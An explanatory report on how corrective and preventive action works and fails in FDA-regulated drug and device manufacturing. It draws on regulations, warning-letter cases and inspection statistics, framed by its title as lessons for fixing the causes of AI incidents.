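# What failed corrective action in drug manufacturing suggests about fixing the causes of AI incidents

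## How corrective action and certification work

Corrective and preventive action (CAPA) is the procedure by which a manufacturer finds the cause of a failure, removes it and tries to prevent similar failures elsewhere. US makers of drugs and medical devices have worked under some form of it for decades, and their regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), inspects the resulting records. Other industries follow much the same procedure under standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). These standards describe a management system, meaning the policies, roles, procedures and records through which an organisation controls its work. An outside auditor can certify that a firm's system meets a standard. Since 2023, one standard, ISO/IEC 42001, has covered organisations that develop or use AI.

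A certificate or a clean inspection is evidence that a firm has a documented procedure for fixing the causes of problems. Drug and device manufacturing is a good place to study how well having such a procedure predicts whether the causes get fixed, because regulators have spent years comparing firms' procedures with what happened on the factory floor and have published much of what they found.

### One contamination, from detection to closure

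In a hypothetical plant that fills bottles of liquid medicine, a routine laboratory test finds bacteria in a finished batch. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) describes the workflow that such a finding sets off in a drug plant, which the hypothetical plant can follow.

After the contamination is detected, staff open a deviation record and grade how severe the problem is. To contain it, the plant stops the line, puts the batch on hold, and traces the other batches that ran through the same equipment. It tests samples from those batches, finds them clean, and then destroys the contaminated batch.

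Everything up to this point is correction, which deals with the faulty item itself and does not change how likely the fault is in the next batch. FDA's *Quality Systems Approach to Pharmaceutical CGMP Regulations* (2006) lists a firm's choices at this stage: correct the fault, reject the product, use it for a purpose where the fault does not matter, or let it through with a written justification. (CGMP, current good manufacturing practice, is the set of legally binding US rules for making drugs.)

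The investigation is meant to do that by finding the cause. The usual tools, according to Rombach and colleagues, include Ishikawa diagrams, which sort candidate causes into groups such as equipment, materials and people, and the "five whys", in which investigators ask why again after each answer. In the invented plant, the first answer is that bacteria got in because a worn gasket in a valve trapped residue that the cleaning fluid could not reach. The gasket was worn because nobody had replaced it. Nobody had replaced it because the valve was missing from the maintenance schedule. The valve was missing because engineers had added it during a refit, and no procedure required them to update the schedule.

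A root cause is a cause whose removal would prevent recurrence, and this incident has more than one candidate. Replacing the gasket is closer to a correction of the machine, because the contamination will return when the new gasket wears out. Putting the valve on the schedule is a corrective action, a change meant to remove the cause so that the failure does not recur. Changing the refit procedure goes further and covers parts not yet installed. If a second line has the same valve but has never had a contaminated batch, adding that valve to the schedule is preventive action.

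Joe Tartal, an FDA official who trains device makers, gives a more everyday example in FDA's *Corrective and Preventive Actions*. Fixing a misspelled word on a slide is a correction, while adding a spell-check to the process for preparing slides is a corrective action. If the spell-checker then starts changing correct words, the fix has caused a new fault, so firms also have to check their fixes for side effects.

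Firms set thresholds for deciding which deviations go through the full corrective action process. Tartal's example of a deviation that should qualify is a process with a known rejection rate of 5% that starts rejecting 10%. If a firm's records repeatedly show retraining as the corrective action, Tartal doubts that anyone looked very hard for the cause. At the invented plant, a hurried investigator could blame the operator who cleaned the line, book a training session and fill in every box on the form, but leave the gasket in place. Other firms, in Tartal's experience, complete the investigation and choose the right action but never carry it out.

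Someone other than the investigator must approve the plan. The plant then makes the changes and records them. An effectiveness check later tests whether the contamination has stopped. If the check passes, quality staff close the case and keep all the documents. The file easily proves that the plant carried out its plan, since the new gasket and revised schedule are there to see, but it is much harder to prove that the plan worked.

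### What the law requires

The binding drug rule requires less than this workflow might suggest. *§ 211.192 Production record review*, in the eCFR's online text of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a firm to thoroughly investigate any unexplained discrepancy or batch failure, even if the batch has not left the plant. The firm must extend the investigation to other batches and products that the same fault may have affected, and keep a written record that includes "the conclusions and followup". The terms "root cause", "corrective action" and "effectiveness" do not appear in the section.

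Guidance adds to what the regulations require. In its 2006 document, the FDA recommends procedures for investigating the root cause, choosing an action, taking it within a set time and evaluating whether it worked. A table in the same document links corrective action to section 211.192 but lists no regulation for preventive action. ICH's *Pharmaceutical Quality System* (Q10) is a guideline that drug regulators and industry bodies from several regions agreed in 2008. It recommends a structured investigation to find the root cause, with effort in proportion to the risk, and, once the product is in commercial manufacture, evaluating whether the action worked. But in the US edition, *Q10 Pharmaceutical Quality System* (2009), the FDA notes that anything beyond existing manufacturing rules is optional.

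The guidance still has some force because of how Congress wrote the statute. The passage reproduced in Part 11 Solutions' *Data Integrity and Compliance FDA Guidance* counts a drug as adulterated if the methods or controls used to make it fall short of good manufacturing practice. The FDA can therefore cite a firm for an investigation that was not thorough, even without finding a defective drug, and a shallow search for the cause is evidence that the investigation was not thorough.

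The medical device regulation referred to CAPA by name. Section 820.100, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), required procedures for seven activities, starting with analyzing complaints, returned products and other data for signs of recurring problems. Another was verifying or validating each action to ensure that it "is effective and does not adversely affect the finished device". Device makers therefore had an explicit legal duty to check effectiveness, while drug makers had only a recommendation to do so.

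That text lapsed on 2 February 2026. FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* explains the replacement, which incorporates ISO 13485, the international quality-management standard for device makers. The agency judged the old and new requirements substantially similar overall. One difference relevant to corrective action is that FDA investigators may now read a device maker's internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews. Under the old rule, they could ask only for a manager's written statement that the audits had taken place and that the firm had undertaken any required corrective action.

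### From inspection to court

When FDA investigators see conditions that may violate the law, they list them on a Form 483 and give it to the firm's management at the end of the inspection. Former FDA commissioner Robert Califf stresses in *The Much-Feared FDA Form 483* that the form is not the agency's final action. The firm can reply in writing, and it usually first presents its corrective action plan to the FDA in that reply. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance for Responses to Form 483 Drug CGMP Inspections*, the agency's draft guidance on these replies puts most weight on robust corrective and preventive action (CAPA) and management oversight.

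The FDA then puts the inspection into one of three classes. "No action indicated" means investigators found nothing objectionable enough to pursue. "Voluntary action indicated" means they found problems that the agency leaves the firm to fix. "Official action indicated", or OAI, means the agency considers regulatory action warranted.

A warning letter is the usual next step in an OAI case. The FDA publishes these letters, which state the violations, assess the firm's reply and demand remedies. Its demands for proof of remediation have become more detailed and standardised over time, according to Parexel's *Critical Differences Between a Form FDA 483 and Warning Letters*. The agency can also hold a regulatory meeting with the firm or issue an import alert, which lets border staff detain a foreign plant's products. Seizure, injunction and prosecution are more serious. The FDA considers it possible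 in theory to go straight from a routine inspection to one of these three, but rare if it happens at all. Injunction cases often end in a consent decree, a court order agreed to by the firm that can halt production until the plant meets set conditions.

From 1999 until February 2026, FDA investigators inspecting device makers worked from the agency's *Guide to Inspections of Quality Systems* (1999), which set ten objectives for reviewing corrective and preventive action (CAPA). They began with the written procedure, then checked a sample of records. They rightly judged effectiveness by looking for similar problems that had occurred after the fix. The guide allowed about one day for the whole CAPA review. Under the programme that replaced it, investigators may give corrective action less attention. The FDA Group's *QMSR Is Live, QSIT Is Gone*, a consultancy's account, reports that CAPA is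 no longer a mandatory element in most types of device inspection.

### Inspection and certification compared

The FDA inspects US drug plants under law but does not certify them, and no private certificate replaces an inspection. A certification audit is a different arrangement from an inspection, even when the auditor and the FDA investigator ask for the same files.

| | FDA inspection | Certification audit |
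|---|---|---|
| Yardstick | Federal law | A standard that the firm has chosen to meet |
| Who pays | Taxpayers, and industry through fees set in law | The audited firm, which also picks the auditor |
| Powers | Legal right to enter the plant and examine records | Whatever access the contract gives |
| Timing | Set by the agency according to risk | Every year, on a three-year plan |
| Sampling | Areas and records that the investigator selects | Areas and records within a scope agreed beforehand |
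| Publicity | Warning letters and many citations are public | The certificate is public, the audit report normally is not |
| Sanctions | Warning letter, import alert, seizure, injunction, prosecution | Suspension or loss of the certificate |

The difference that critics of certification raise most often is that the audited firm pays the auditor, who can lose the client by being too strict. For an outsider trying to learn whether a firm fixes its faults, it may matter just as much whether the findings are public. The FDA discloses its inspection citations partly so that buyers can make informed choices. According to FDA's *Inspection Observations*, the yearly spreadsheets leave out any Form 483 that staff prepared by hand, but an outsider can still find out what an investigator objected to at a named plant. A certificate holder's customers generally learn only that the auditor was eventually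 satisfied.

Regulators and certification auditors also have very different powers. If a foreign device maker refused to let the FDA complete an inspection, the Code of Federal Regulations directed the agency to treat its devices as adulterated, which closed the US market to them. A certification auditor who is denied access can withhold the certificate, but that is a serious threat only to firms whose customers insist on one.

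Investigators and auditors share a weakness because both read samples of records that the firm itself wrote. Under the 1999 guide, FDA investigators did not need to cover everything in one visit. The guide gave them sampling tables at 95% and 99% confidence and suggested the 99% table for devices such as life-supporting equipment. In FDA training, Tartal gives firms the rule of thumb that an undocumented activity did not occur. The rule is a sensible way to make firms keep records, but a documented activity may still have achieved nothing.

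### How many clean batches prove a repair?

If the worn gasket in the invented plant gave each batch an independent 1-in-200 chance of contamination, the plant would have about a 90% chance of making 20 clean batches in a row without repairing anything. It could retrain its cleaners, leave the gasket alone, and then close the case after 20 clean batches, judging the retraining effective.

If each batch independently has a probability *p* of contamination, the chance of *n* clean batches in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 20 batches with a 0.5% contamination rate, that is 0.995²⁰, or about 0.90, so a useless fix passes its effectiveness check about nine times in ten. Someone who initially gave the fix a 50% chance of having worked should raise that to only about 52.5% after 20 clean batches.

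If an unrepaired fault affects 0.5% of batches, the plant must make about 600 batches to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The chance that *n* batches all come out clean is 0.995ⁿ, which falls to 5% at *n* = 598. At 100 batches a year, that would take six years. The number of batches needed grows quickly as faults get rarer.

| Fault rate with no repair | Chance that 20 batches are all clean | Batches needed for a 95% chance of seeing the fault |
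|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 12% | 29 |
| 1 in 50 | 67% | 149 |
| 1 in 200 | 90% | 598 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 2,995 |

These figures assume a laboratory test that catches every contaminated batch. If the test misses half of them, the plant sees the fault in only 1 batch in 400 and needs about 1,200 clean batches instead of 600. A partial repair is also harder to judge, because even with a perfect test, a fix that halves the true rate from 1 in 200 to 1 in 400 would produce 600 clean batches in a row about 22% of the time.

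Statisticians use a shortcut for such results called the rule of three. If *n* trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The rule comes from the same equation. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Twenty clean batches therefore put the fault rate below roughly 15%, which is very little evidence that a fault expected in only half a percent of batches has been fixed. The rule also applies to an auditor's sample. If thirty CAPA records picked at random have no defects, up to about 10% of the firm's records could still be defective.

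Firms can shorten the wait by measuring something that goes wrong more often than the final product does. The FDA, for example, suggests extra in-process tests after a change. Suppose the old gasket leaked in 1 production run out of 10, and 1 leak in 20 contaminated the batch, which gives the original contamination rate of 1 batch in 200. The plant can then pressure-test the valve at every run, and 29 tests without a leak would be strong evidence that the leak is gone. That would mean the contamination is gone too only if the investigation was right about the gasket. If the bacteria were coming from the water supply instead, the valve would pass every test and the plant would still lose 1 batch in 200.

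## Warning letters: how corrective action fails in drug plants

Warning letters are the closest public equivalent to case reports on failed corrective action. The FDA writes them only to plants that did badly, so they can show how corrective action fails, but not how often. They also give the firm's side only as the FDA retells it. Redactions of trade secrets often hide the name of the product or the part of the machine where the problem started.

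### Mould on a sterile filling line

Pharmaceutics International, a subsidiary of the manufacturing company Jabil, fills sterile injectable drugs for other firms at a plant in Cockeysville, Maryland. FDA investigators inspected the plant from 23 February to 6 March 2026. The agency set out its findings on 27 August in *Jabil Inc* (2026), a warning letter to Jabil's chief executive.

The critical part of such a plant is the small zone, called Grade A or ISO 5, where the sterile drug is exposed to the air during filling. On 20 March 2024, after a batch had gone through one of the vial machines, staff found the mould *Chaetomium globosum* below part of the machine. The firm investigated but did not properly consider whether the mould had got in during filling, and it released the batch.

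On 4 June 2025, staff found mould on the same line after another batch, and the FDA regards it as the same species. This time the firm rejected the batch. Its investigators proposed no corrective action and wrote that "historically there has never been a mold hit" in the line's Grade A space, although the firm had the first finding on file from less than 15 months earlier.

The redactions hide exactly where staff took the two samples, so the investigators may have thought the 2024 sample came from outside Grade A, though the FDA treats both as findings in the filling area. *Chaetomium globosum* is common in damp buildings, so finding it twice does not prove a single source. But anyone who had looked up the first finding would have had to ask whether both came from the same source.

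In May 2025, an air sample taken during filling grew another fungus, which the firm blamed on a power failure. A surface sample taken after the power came back grew a different species. A separate batch failed its sterility test because of yet another fungus. The firm rejected that batch and recorded the cause as "undetermined" without examining all the ways a fungus could have travelled through the cleanrooms. Fungal findings in the filling suites and surrounding rooms had risen significantly since 2023. The firm rejected the bad batches, which was only correction, and kept closing investigations without robust corrective action.

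Investigators also compared the paperwork with what operators did. An operator intervenes whenever they reach into the line, for example to remove a fallen vial, and each intervention can introduce contamination. The record for a batch filled on 6 February 2026 listed 12 interventions, while other records indicated about 200. If that batch had been found contaminated, anyone investigating whether an operator was responsible would have started with a list missing about 94% of the interventions.

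In its reply of 27 March, the firm promised to analyse trends routinely, strengthen its investigations and review old ones. It also defended its earlier conclusions that the products were unaffected, citing a lack of sterility failures, adverse trends and complaints. The FDA rejected the reply because it did not address the source of the fungi or, specifically, the failed sterility test. The firm had found no adverse trend in its monitoring data since 2024, but FDA investigators had seen its staff swab too little of the equipment in too few places for the data to show that the line was clean.

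The agency added, "Procedural updates and training alone do not address the systemic failures" that let poor investigations continue unnoticed by the quality unit, the department that must approve or reject each batch. This point applies well beyond this plant, and the agency had used the identical sentence four months earlier in a letter to another manufacturer, CareFusion 213.

### Where investigations and fixes go wrong

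Sometimes a firm never finds a cause. Hikal, an Indian maker of active ingredients, had received about 22 complaints of metal contamination since 2020, according to FDA's *Hikal Limited* (2025). In one case, the firm noted that the lot was the first made after a facility change and that cleaning might have left particles behind, but it concluded "no exact root cause identified". It also called the particles technically unavoidable, under an industry standard for inactive ingredients. That contradicts the cleaning explanation, because the standard covers particles inherent to a product and excludes dirt that cleaning should have removed.

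Some faults leave too little evidence to identify a cause, and writing "undetermined" is then more honest than inventing one. But it leaves the firm with nothing specific to fix, so the FDA expects the firm to keep looking. After the inspection, Hikal tested its metal detector and reported that it worked. The FDA replied that this was inconsistent with customers finding metal in the product.

Other firms name a cause that they cannot support. Intas Pharmaceuticals, also in India, had tablets that kept testing below their labelled strength while in storage. FDA's *Intas Pharmaceuticals Limited* (2026) describes a low result that the laboratory threw out as a "solution preparation error", even though its own first check had found the preparation "satisfactory". The final report left out the original result. Blaming the laboratory is tempting because if the analyst made a mistake, the tablets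 never failed and nobody has to investigate the production line.

OraLabs, a Colorado maker of over-the-counter products, found too many bacteria in a product and identified *Bacillus cereus*. The firm decided that the most likely source was contamination during manufacturing, not a laboratory error, but still invalidated the result because the species was not among the pathogens listed on the product's certificate of analysis. In *OraLabs, Inc* (2026), FDA objected that the quality unit then released lots with such results. It also rejected the firm's reply, which offered a review of procedures, more documentation and training.

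An unproven explanation may still be true. At International Medication Systems in California, a monitoring plate beside the sterile filling area grew masses of bacteria and contained insect larvae. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA warns drugmakers over contamination controls, inadequate investigations* that the firm suspected insects had got into the sealed plates. The FDA called this an "unsubstantiated hypothesis". The firm released the lot of epinephrine and later recalled it. Its recall notice, which the California Board of Pharmacy (2026) passed on to pharmacies, reported no evidence of contaminated units and no complaints. The notice doesn't settle whether the insects were in the plates or the room, and the firm should have found out before releasing the lot.

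A firm can also identify a plausible cause and then look for it in only one batch. CareFusion 213, owned by the medical technology company Becton Dickinson, makes sterile products in El Paso, Texas. It had received more than 2,500 complaints since September 2023. In one investigation into black specks and possible mould, it concluded that particles had probably come from the manufacturing environment, but it did not examine other batches exposed to the same environment, according to the FDA's *CareFusion 213, LLC* (2026). The file ended with the statement that "a project has been opened to further investigate the reported issue". The FDA found no evidence that anyone had started the project.

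The same plant recalled a product after a sterility failure that it traced to flaws in a sealing material. The supplier had told CareFusion that such flaws were inherent and impossible to eliminate entirely. CareFusion checked batches made with the same lot of material but not batches made with the supplier's other lots. It checked those only after the FDA inspection, found more flaws but no more sterility failures, and decided that the failure was confined to the recalled lot. The FDA disagreed, because a flaw inherent to the supplier's process can breach the seal in any lot. The absence of further sterility failures is some reassurance, but the plant still needed a way to catch the next flaw that breached a seal.

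Smaller firms make simpler versions of the same mistake. FDA's *Absolutely Natural* (2025) describes a batch that failed tests for bacteria in July 2024. The firm rejected the batch but did not adequately assess the cause and did not extend the investigation to other batches.

Firms that receive these letters most readily offer to retrain staff and rewrite procedures. FDA's *K.C. Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (2026) describes operators leaning their upper bodies into the barrier around a filling line at a firm that makes sterile over-the-counter products in Pomona, California. Shorter operators also opened the barrier for jobs that were hard to reach, while taller colleagues could work as intended. The firm promised to retrain the operators and revise its procedures. Training could not make those jobs easier to reach, and the agency faulted the firm for not reconsidering the design of the line.

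The laboratory at Cdymax, an Indian maker of active ingredients, repeatedly found an unknown substance in stored samples. It discarded those results after a retest passed, and nobody identified the substance. The trade-press report *FDA Warning Letter* quotes the agency's objection that the firm then ordered refresher training even though its own investigation had found the analyst trained and qualified. The plant had recorded about 1,500 laboratory incidents since 2023.

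Firms also close cases without finding out whether the fix worked. Hikal had already taken corrective action over foreign material when a customer reported more of it in eight lots. Hikal investigated again and closed the case, but the FDA counted about 28 complaints of foreign material after that. The FDA does not mention whether Hikal checked that the fix worked. If it did, the check either missed the complaints or led to no further action.

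Those 28 complaints may come from different faults rather than one that kept recurring. The FDA's (2025) Form 483 from the inspection lists complaints about hair and the head of a cable tie, which probably got into the product in different ways. This is one reason an effectiveness check needs a specific cause to test. If the firm has recorded only "foreign material", it cannot tell whether the last fix failed or a new problem has appeared.

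Intas did at least keep testing. It changed how it processed the tablets and how the laboratory prepared samples, and it twice changed the expiry period, but its stability tests kept failing. The firm had the data it needed to judge the fixes, but no convincing explanation of why they had not worked. It attributed one failure to "product behavior".

Finally, a firm can handle each case separately and miss the trend, as Pharmaceutics International's "never" illustrates. Hikal's risk assessment gave one contamination complaint the lowest probability rating despite repeated similar complaints. The FDA asked for a rating method that accounts for how often complaints arrive and automatically escalates repeated ones.

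These failures tend to lead to one another. If investigators find no cause, they have to recommend something general, and retraining is always available. Without a specific cause, the plant has nothing obvious to measure afterwards, so it records that the training took place and closes the file. When the fault returns, the old file contains little to help anyone recognise it.

### What the FDA demands afterwards

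The FDA's demands are now so standardised that whole paragraphs recur from letter to letter. After a failure to investigate, the agency typically wants:

- an independent assessment of the firm's whole system for investigating failures, including how competent its investigators are, how widely they search and whether their corrective actions work;
- a separate independent assessment of the CAPA programme, including whether executive management fully supports it;
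- a retrospective review, often of the past three years, of complaints or of failed tests that the firm discarded;
- an assessment of the risk from drugs already sold, with tests on retained samples and recalls if necessary;
- a plan to give the quality unit enough authority and resources to do its job.

The retrospective review is the most demanding of these, because it re-examines the company's past reasons for discarding test results. In FDA's *Ava Inc* (2026), for example, the agency told an Illinois drug maker to have an independent reviewer decide, for every discarded result, whether the evidence of laboratory error was conclusive. Where it was not, the reviewer had to look for a cause in the plant by examining production records, equipment, raw materials and past failures.

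The FDA also recommended that Jabil and K.C. Pharmaceuticals each hire a consultant to audit all six parts of the operation, including materials and the laboratory, and evaluate "the completion and efficacy" of the corrective actions before the firm tried to resolve its case with the agency. Ava must commit to at least two years of annual consultant audits to help evaluate whether its fixes worked.

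Executives cannot pass the responsibility to the consultant. The FDA writes that they remain responsible for resolving every deficiency, and it treats repeat violations as evidence against managers. Spa de Soleil, a California maker of skin products, had similar violations in 2021 and in the inspection that led to its 2026 letter. Eglovitch quotes the FDA's conclusion that "executive management oversight and control" over manufacturing was inadequate. *FDA cites companies for CGMP violations, informed consent failure*, from the news service of the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, reports the same wording about a firm that had proposed specific remedies when the agency cited it in 2016 and 2020.

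Much of what the FDA demands is paperwork, and a firm pays its own consultant, as it would a certification auditor. At Intas, outside consultants assessed data integrity risks in 2024. In September 2025, FDA investigators found that a quality employee had asked a software vendor to change an electronic batch record without the change appearing in the audit trail, the automatic log of changes. The FDA asked for checks on whether the corrective actions from the consultants' assessment were effective. Its demands are more convincing when they involve physical change or direct observation, such as the redesign of filling lines and cleanrooms that it wants from Jabil.

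### When the violations return

The FDA had already sent K.C. Pharmaceuticals a warning letter in August 2023 and held a regulatory meeting with it in January 2025, but by the 2026 inspection the firm had still not completed what it promised at that meeting. The first letter criticised its smoke studies, in which staff release visible smoke to check that clean air flows properly over the product. Investigators in 2026 found the smoke studies inadequate again, in some cases because the camera was behind the operator and could not show how the operator affected the airflow.

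K.C. had strong evidence that its process was unsafe. In a media fill, staff run the line with nutrient broth in place of the drug and check whether anything grows. K.C.'s media fills failed in June, September and November 2024, but the firm kept making and releasing sterile products despite these results. It recalled the affected drugs only in February 2026 and agreed to suspend production. The FDA called its earlier corrective actions "neither effective nor durable".

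The longest case is that of Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs. FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma* lists warning letters to its plants in 2002, 2006, 2008 and 2009. In January 2012, a court entered a consent decree against the company. According to PharmTech (2012), the decree barred four plants from making drugs for the US market until they met US standards and required Ranbaxy to withdraw any drug applications containing untrue statements. The company also had to bring in a third-party expert, according to RAPS. In 2013, Ranbaxy pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $500 million over false claims, manufacturing violations and false statements to the FDA.

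The decree originally covered four plants. In September 2013, the FDA added a plant at Mohali, in Punjab, which it had inspected twice in late 2012, and stopped its drugs from entering the US. Sun Pharmaceutical Industries completed its merger with Ranbaxy in March 2015. Two years later, the FDA allowed Mohali to resume production but kept it under the decree, which later proved useful.

FDA's *Consent Decree Correspondence / Non-Compliance Letter* (2023) describes what investigators found when they returned in August 2022. Batches of clonazepam, a sedative, contained traces of clozapine, an antipsychotic that the plant had made on the same equipment. Sun calculated how much carry-over it considered acceptable but never found the source. After an internal disclosure that employees had backdated records, the firm interviewed the accused and started training. But it did not interview several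 of the quality reviewers, establish the extent of the backdating, or thoroughly investigate a similar disclosure.

In a third problem at Mohali, corrective action failed by the firm's own measure. Tablets of ranolazine, a heart drug, kept failing tests of how fast they dissolve, and Sun rejected 17 batches between January 2020 and July 2022. Sun tracked a process capability index, commonly calculated as the distance from the average result to the nearest limit, divided by three standard deviations. A low value means normal variation will push some batches over the limit. Sun took corrective action in September 2021, but the index did not appear to reach a desirable level, and the plant kept making the tablets.

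The FDA no longer trusted the Mohali plant's quality system, so it used the 2012 decree to order Sun to hire an independent expert before releasing any more of the plant's drugs to the US. The expert must watch the manufacture and testing of every batch intended for the US, examine the raw data and certify each batch in writing. These controls last at least twelve months and continue until the FDA is satisfied that the plant complies. Sun disclosed the agency's directions in April 2023, and Indian Pharma Post's *USFDA suggests corrective measures to Sun Pharmaceuticals Mohali facility* (2023) reported a temporary pause in releasing batches.

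Calling this one fault that survived for a decade would oversimplify it. The backdated records resemble Ranbaxy's history of unreliable data, but the ranolazine tablets are a different problem, and five years passed between the reopening and the bad inspection. Sun's problems were also not all inherited from Ranbaxy. The FDA sent warning letters in 2015 and 2022 to Sun's plant at Halol, which had no connection with Ranbaxy. RAPS's *FDA again warns Sun Pharma over Dadra facility* describes a warning letter that repeated earlier findings at a third Sun plant.

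Even when the FDA bans imports from a factory, it may exempt some of the factory's drugs. *Threat in Your Medicine Cabinet* (Hwang and colleagues, 2025), a ProPublica investigation, found that the agency had done this for at least 22 foreign factories over a dozen years. The FDA has to consider supply as well as safety, and its warning letters ask firms to contact its drug-shortage staff before doing anything likely to interrupt production. A firm whose drugs are hard to replace may therefore have less to fear from a repeat violation.

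### How records exposed the faults

The paperwork is still useful, because investigators made many of their most damaging findings by comparing one record with another.

| Plant | What the plant's record stated | What investigators compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceutics International | 12 interventions during one batch | Other records indicating about 200 |
| Mohali | An employee took water samples at stated times and places | Badge records placing the employee in another building |
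| Ava | Staff tested drugs on an infrared instrument in late September 2025 | An audit trail with no activity from 23 to 30 September |
| Intas | A batch record with no sign of any alteration | Messages asking a vendor to replace an employee number |

In both the Mohali and Ava cases, staff wrote one record to show they had followed the rules, and a machine logged the other automatically. Machine logs are harder to alter, though they can also be wrong. Ava's analyst told investigators that the infrared system often crashed, which might explain the missing activity. The FDA did not accuse the firm of inventing the tests, but asked it to analyse the effect of past crashes.

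Ava's other records were harder to explain innocently. Investigators found deleted test runs in a computer's recycle bin and results from "trial injections", in which analysts ran a sample before the official test. When one trial result fell outside the limit, the analyst repeated the test until the result came within it, and the laboratory reported only the passing result.

Ava's written procedure for that instrument required a trial injection "only for information purposes" and excluded the result from the raw data. The FDA objected that the procedure directed staff to break basic manufacturing rules. An auditor who checked only whether analysts followed the procedure could have passed the laboratory.

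Records also fail as evidence when there is nothing to check them against. Cleaning logs at CareFusion's El Paso plant recorded that staff had cleaned the main production area, the packaging lines and two washing rooms. FDA investigators inspected those areas themselves and found residue on the air vents, walls and equipment.

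## Inspection data: how common the failures are and whether plants improve

In the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, FDA investigators cited drug plants 116 times for failing to investigate discrepancies properly. The only more common citation, issued 184 times, was for failing to follow the quality unit's written procedures. RAPS's *FDA official details top GMP violations cited in inspection reports* gives these counts from a conference talk by Simone Pitts, an FDA drug investigator.

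The newest counts are higher. GMP Insiders' *FY 2025 FDA Inspection Observations*, a trade site's tally of the FDA's latest yearly spreadsheet, lists 164 citations for poor investigations and 243 for quality-unit procedures, out of 2,837 drug citations. Device makers were most often cited for inadequate or missing CAPA procedures, which accounted for 279 of 2,660 device citations, or about a tenth. Investigators cited poor CAPA documentation another 63 times.

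More inspections produce more citations, so these counts should be compared with the number of inspections. FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* lists 972 drug quality inspections in fiscal 2024 and 1,248 in fiscal 2025. For devices, Reed Smith's *FDA inspections in 2025* (2025) gives a figure of about 2,330 inspections, which the law firm took from the FDA's public dashboard.

| Citation | Fiscal year | Citations | Inspections | Citations per 100 inspections |
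|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs: quality-unit procedures | 2024 | 184 | 972 | 19 |
| Drugs: quality-unit procedures | 2025 | 243 | 1,248 | 19 |
| Drugs: poor investigations | 2024 | 116 | 972 | 12 |
| Drugs: poor investigations | 2025 | 164 | 1,248 | 13 |
| Devices: CAPA procedures | 2025 | 279 | about 2,330 | 12 |

Inspectors cited a poor investigation in roughly one drug inspection in eight, assuming they never issued the same citation twice in one inspection. Most of the increase in these citations between the two years came from more inspections.

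But that conclusion depends on the denominator. The dashboard also has a total for drugs, which Reed Smith puts at about 1,930 inspections in 2024 and 1,900 in 2025. Against that total, the rate of citations for poor investigations rose from 6% to almost 9%, which looks like a real deterioration. The dashboard excludes inspections done before a drug is approved, so its larger total must include other kinds of visit, some of which probably had nothing to do with a production line.

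The quality report is a better match for manufacturing citations, but its two years may not be comparable either. The 2025 edition is the first to include plants that make medical gases. Nearly all of those plants are in the US, as were 270 of the 276 extra inspections. The FDA may have inspected more plants, counted more kinds of plant, or both. The rate seems to be around one inspection in ten, with no clear trend.

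### What the spreadsheets leave out

The FDA says its spreadsheets count how often investigators cited each area of regulation, and warns that they are not a complete list of observations. The totals omit forms staff prepared by hand, and they don't show how serious each problem was, whether the same plant had it last time, or whether the plant's fix worked. The FDA's final letter to the firm may also leave out something the investigator cited.

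Some citations cover very different failures. A plant can be cited for its quality-unit procedures because it never wrote any, or because it wrote good ones and ignored them. The second failure is an example of decoupling, a gap between an organisation's formal procedures and its actual work. An auditor who read only the documents would catch the missing procedures but not the decoupling. It would be useful to know how many of the 243 citations were for each failure, but the published total doesn't separate them.

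The counts also depend on investigators' training, so better training would make the industry look worse even if plants' compliance had not changed. In an analysis by a researcher named Macher, reported in Pharma Manufacturing, investigators were 7% more likely to detect noncompliance after completing the FDA's basic drug school. Further training, such as courses on sterilisation, raised the odds again.

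For devices, the series has more or less ended. The FDA replaced its device rule in February 2026, and in the months that followed, the most common observations included risk management, outsourcing and purchasing, and complaint handling (Eglovitch 2026, *FDA official details top observations from QMSR inspections*). CAPA isn't among the five top findings that another FDA official presented that May (Chen 2026, *FDA Medical Device Warning Letter Trends 2024–2026*). This is probably because investigators now follow a different programme, which no longer requires them to review CAPA in most types of inspection, and record their findings under different headings. Device makers can't have improved so much at corrective action in a few months.

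### Why warning letters can't give a failure rate

Inspectors found something objectionable in nearly four in five drug inspections in fiscal 2025. The FDA classed 18% as official action indicated (OAI), 60% as voluntary action indicated and 22% as no action indicated. These figures include 61 inspections by foreign regulators whose work the FDA accepts.

Far fewer inspections led to a warning letter. Hartmann and Oestreich (2026), who work for a consultancy, count 303 letters about drugs and biological products that year. Only 135 followed an inspection, and 16 of those went to clinical investigators or trial sponsors. That leaves 119 letters in a year with more than 1,200 inspections. Most of the 168 letters that did not follow an inspection were about websites, labels and promotion, including more than 60 that the FDA sent in one day in a crackdown on drug advertising.

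Those 119 letters went only to plants where an inspection had gone badly. This is selection bias, which occurs when cases enter a sample because of the thing being measured.

The distortion can be large. Suppose an industry has 1,000 plants, and 200 of them habitually close cases without fixing the cause. Their faults recur until someone notices, so each plant has a 20% chance of receiving a warning letter in a given year. The other 800 are sound, but each has a 1% chance of a letter for an unrelated reason. In an average year, the regulator sends 40 letters to the weak plants and 8 to the sound ones. A reader of all 48 letters would find failed corrective action in 83% of them, although only 20% of the plants have the problem.

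| Weak plants out of 1,000 | Letters to weak plants | Letters to sound plants | Share of letters showing failed corrective action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 9 | 69% |
| 200 | 40 | 8 | 83% |
| 400 | 80 | 6 | 93% |

Corrective action fails at four times as many plants in the bottom row as in the top row, yet the letters look much the same. Counting the letters doesn't solve the problem, because the total depends on how strict the regulator is. If the regulator halved a weak plant's chance of getting a letter from 20% to 10%, 400 weak plants would produce the same 40 letters about failed corrective action that 200 produce now.

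Warning letters are also skewed towards certain products. Sterility problems make up 8% of Form 483 observations but appear in 37% of the forms that lead to a warning letter, according to *FDA Form 483 and Warning Letter Statistics FY2016-FY2026* (2026), a compilation by the consultancy IntuitionLabs. This may be why so many of the best-documented failures involve mould on filling lines. A tablet maker with equally bad investigations is less likely to have them described in public.

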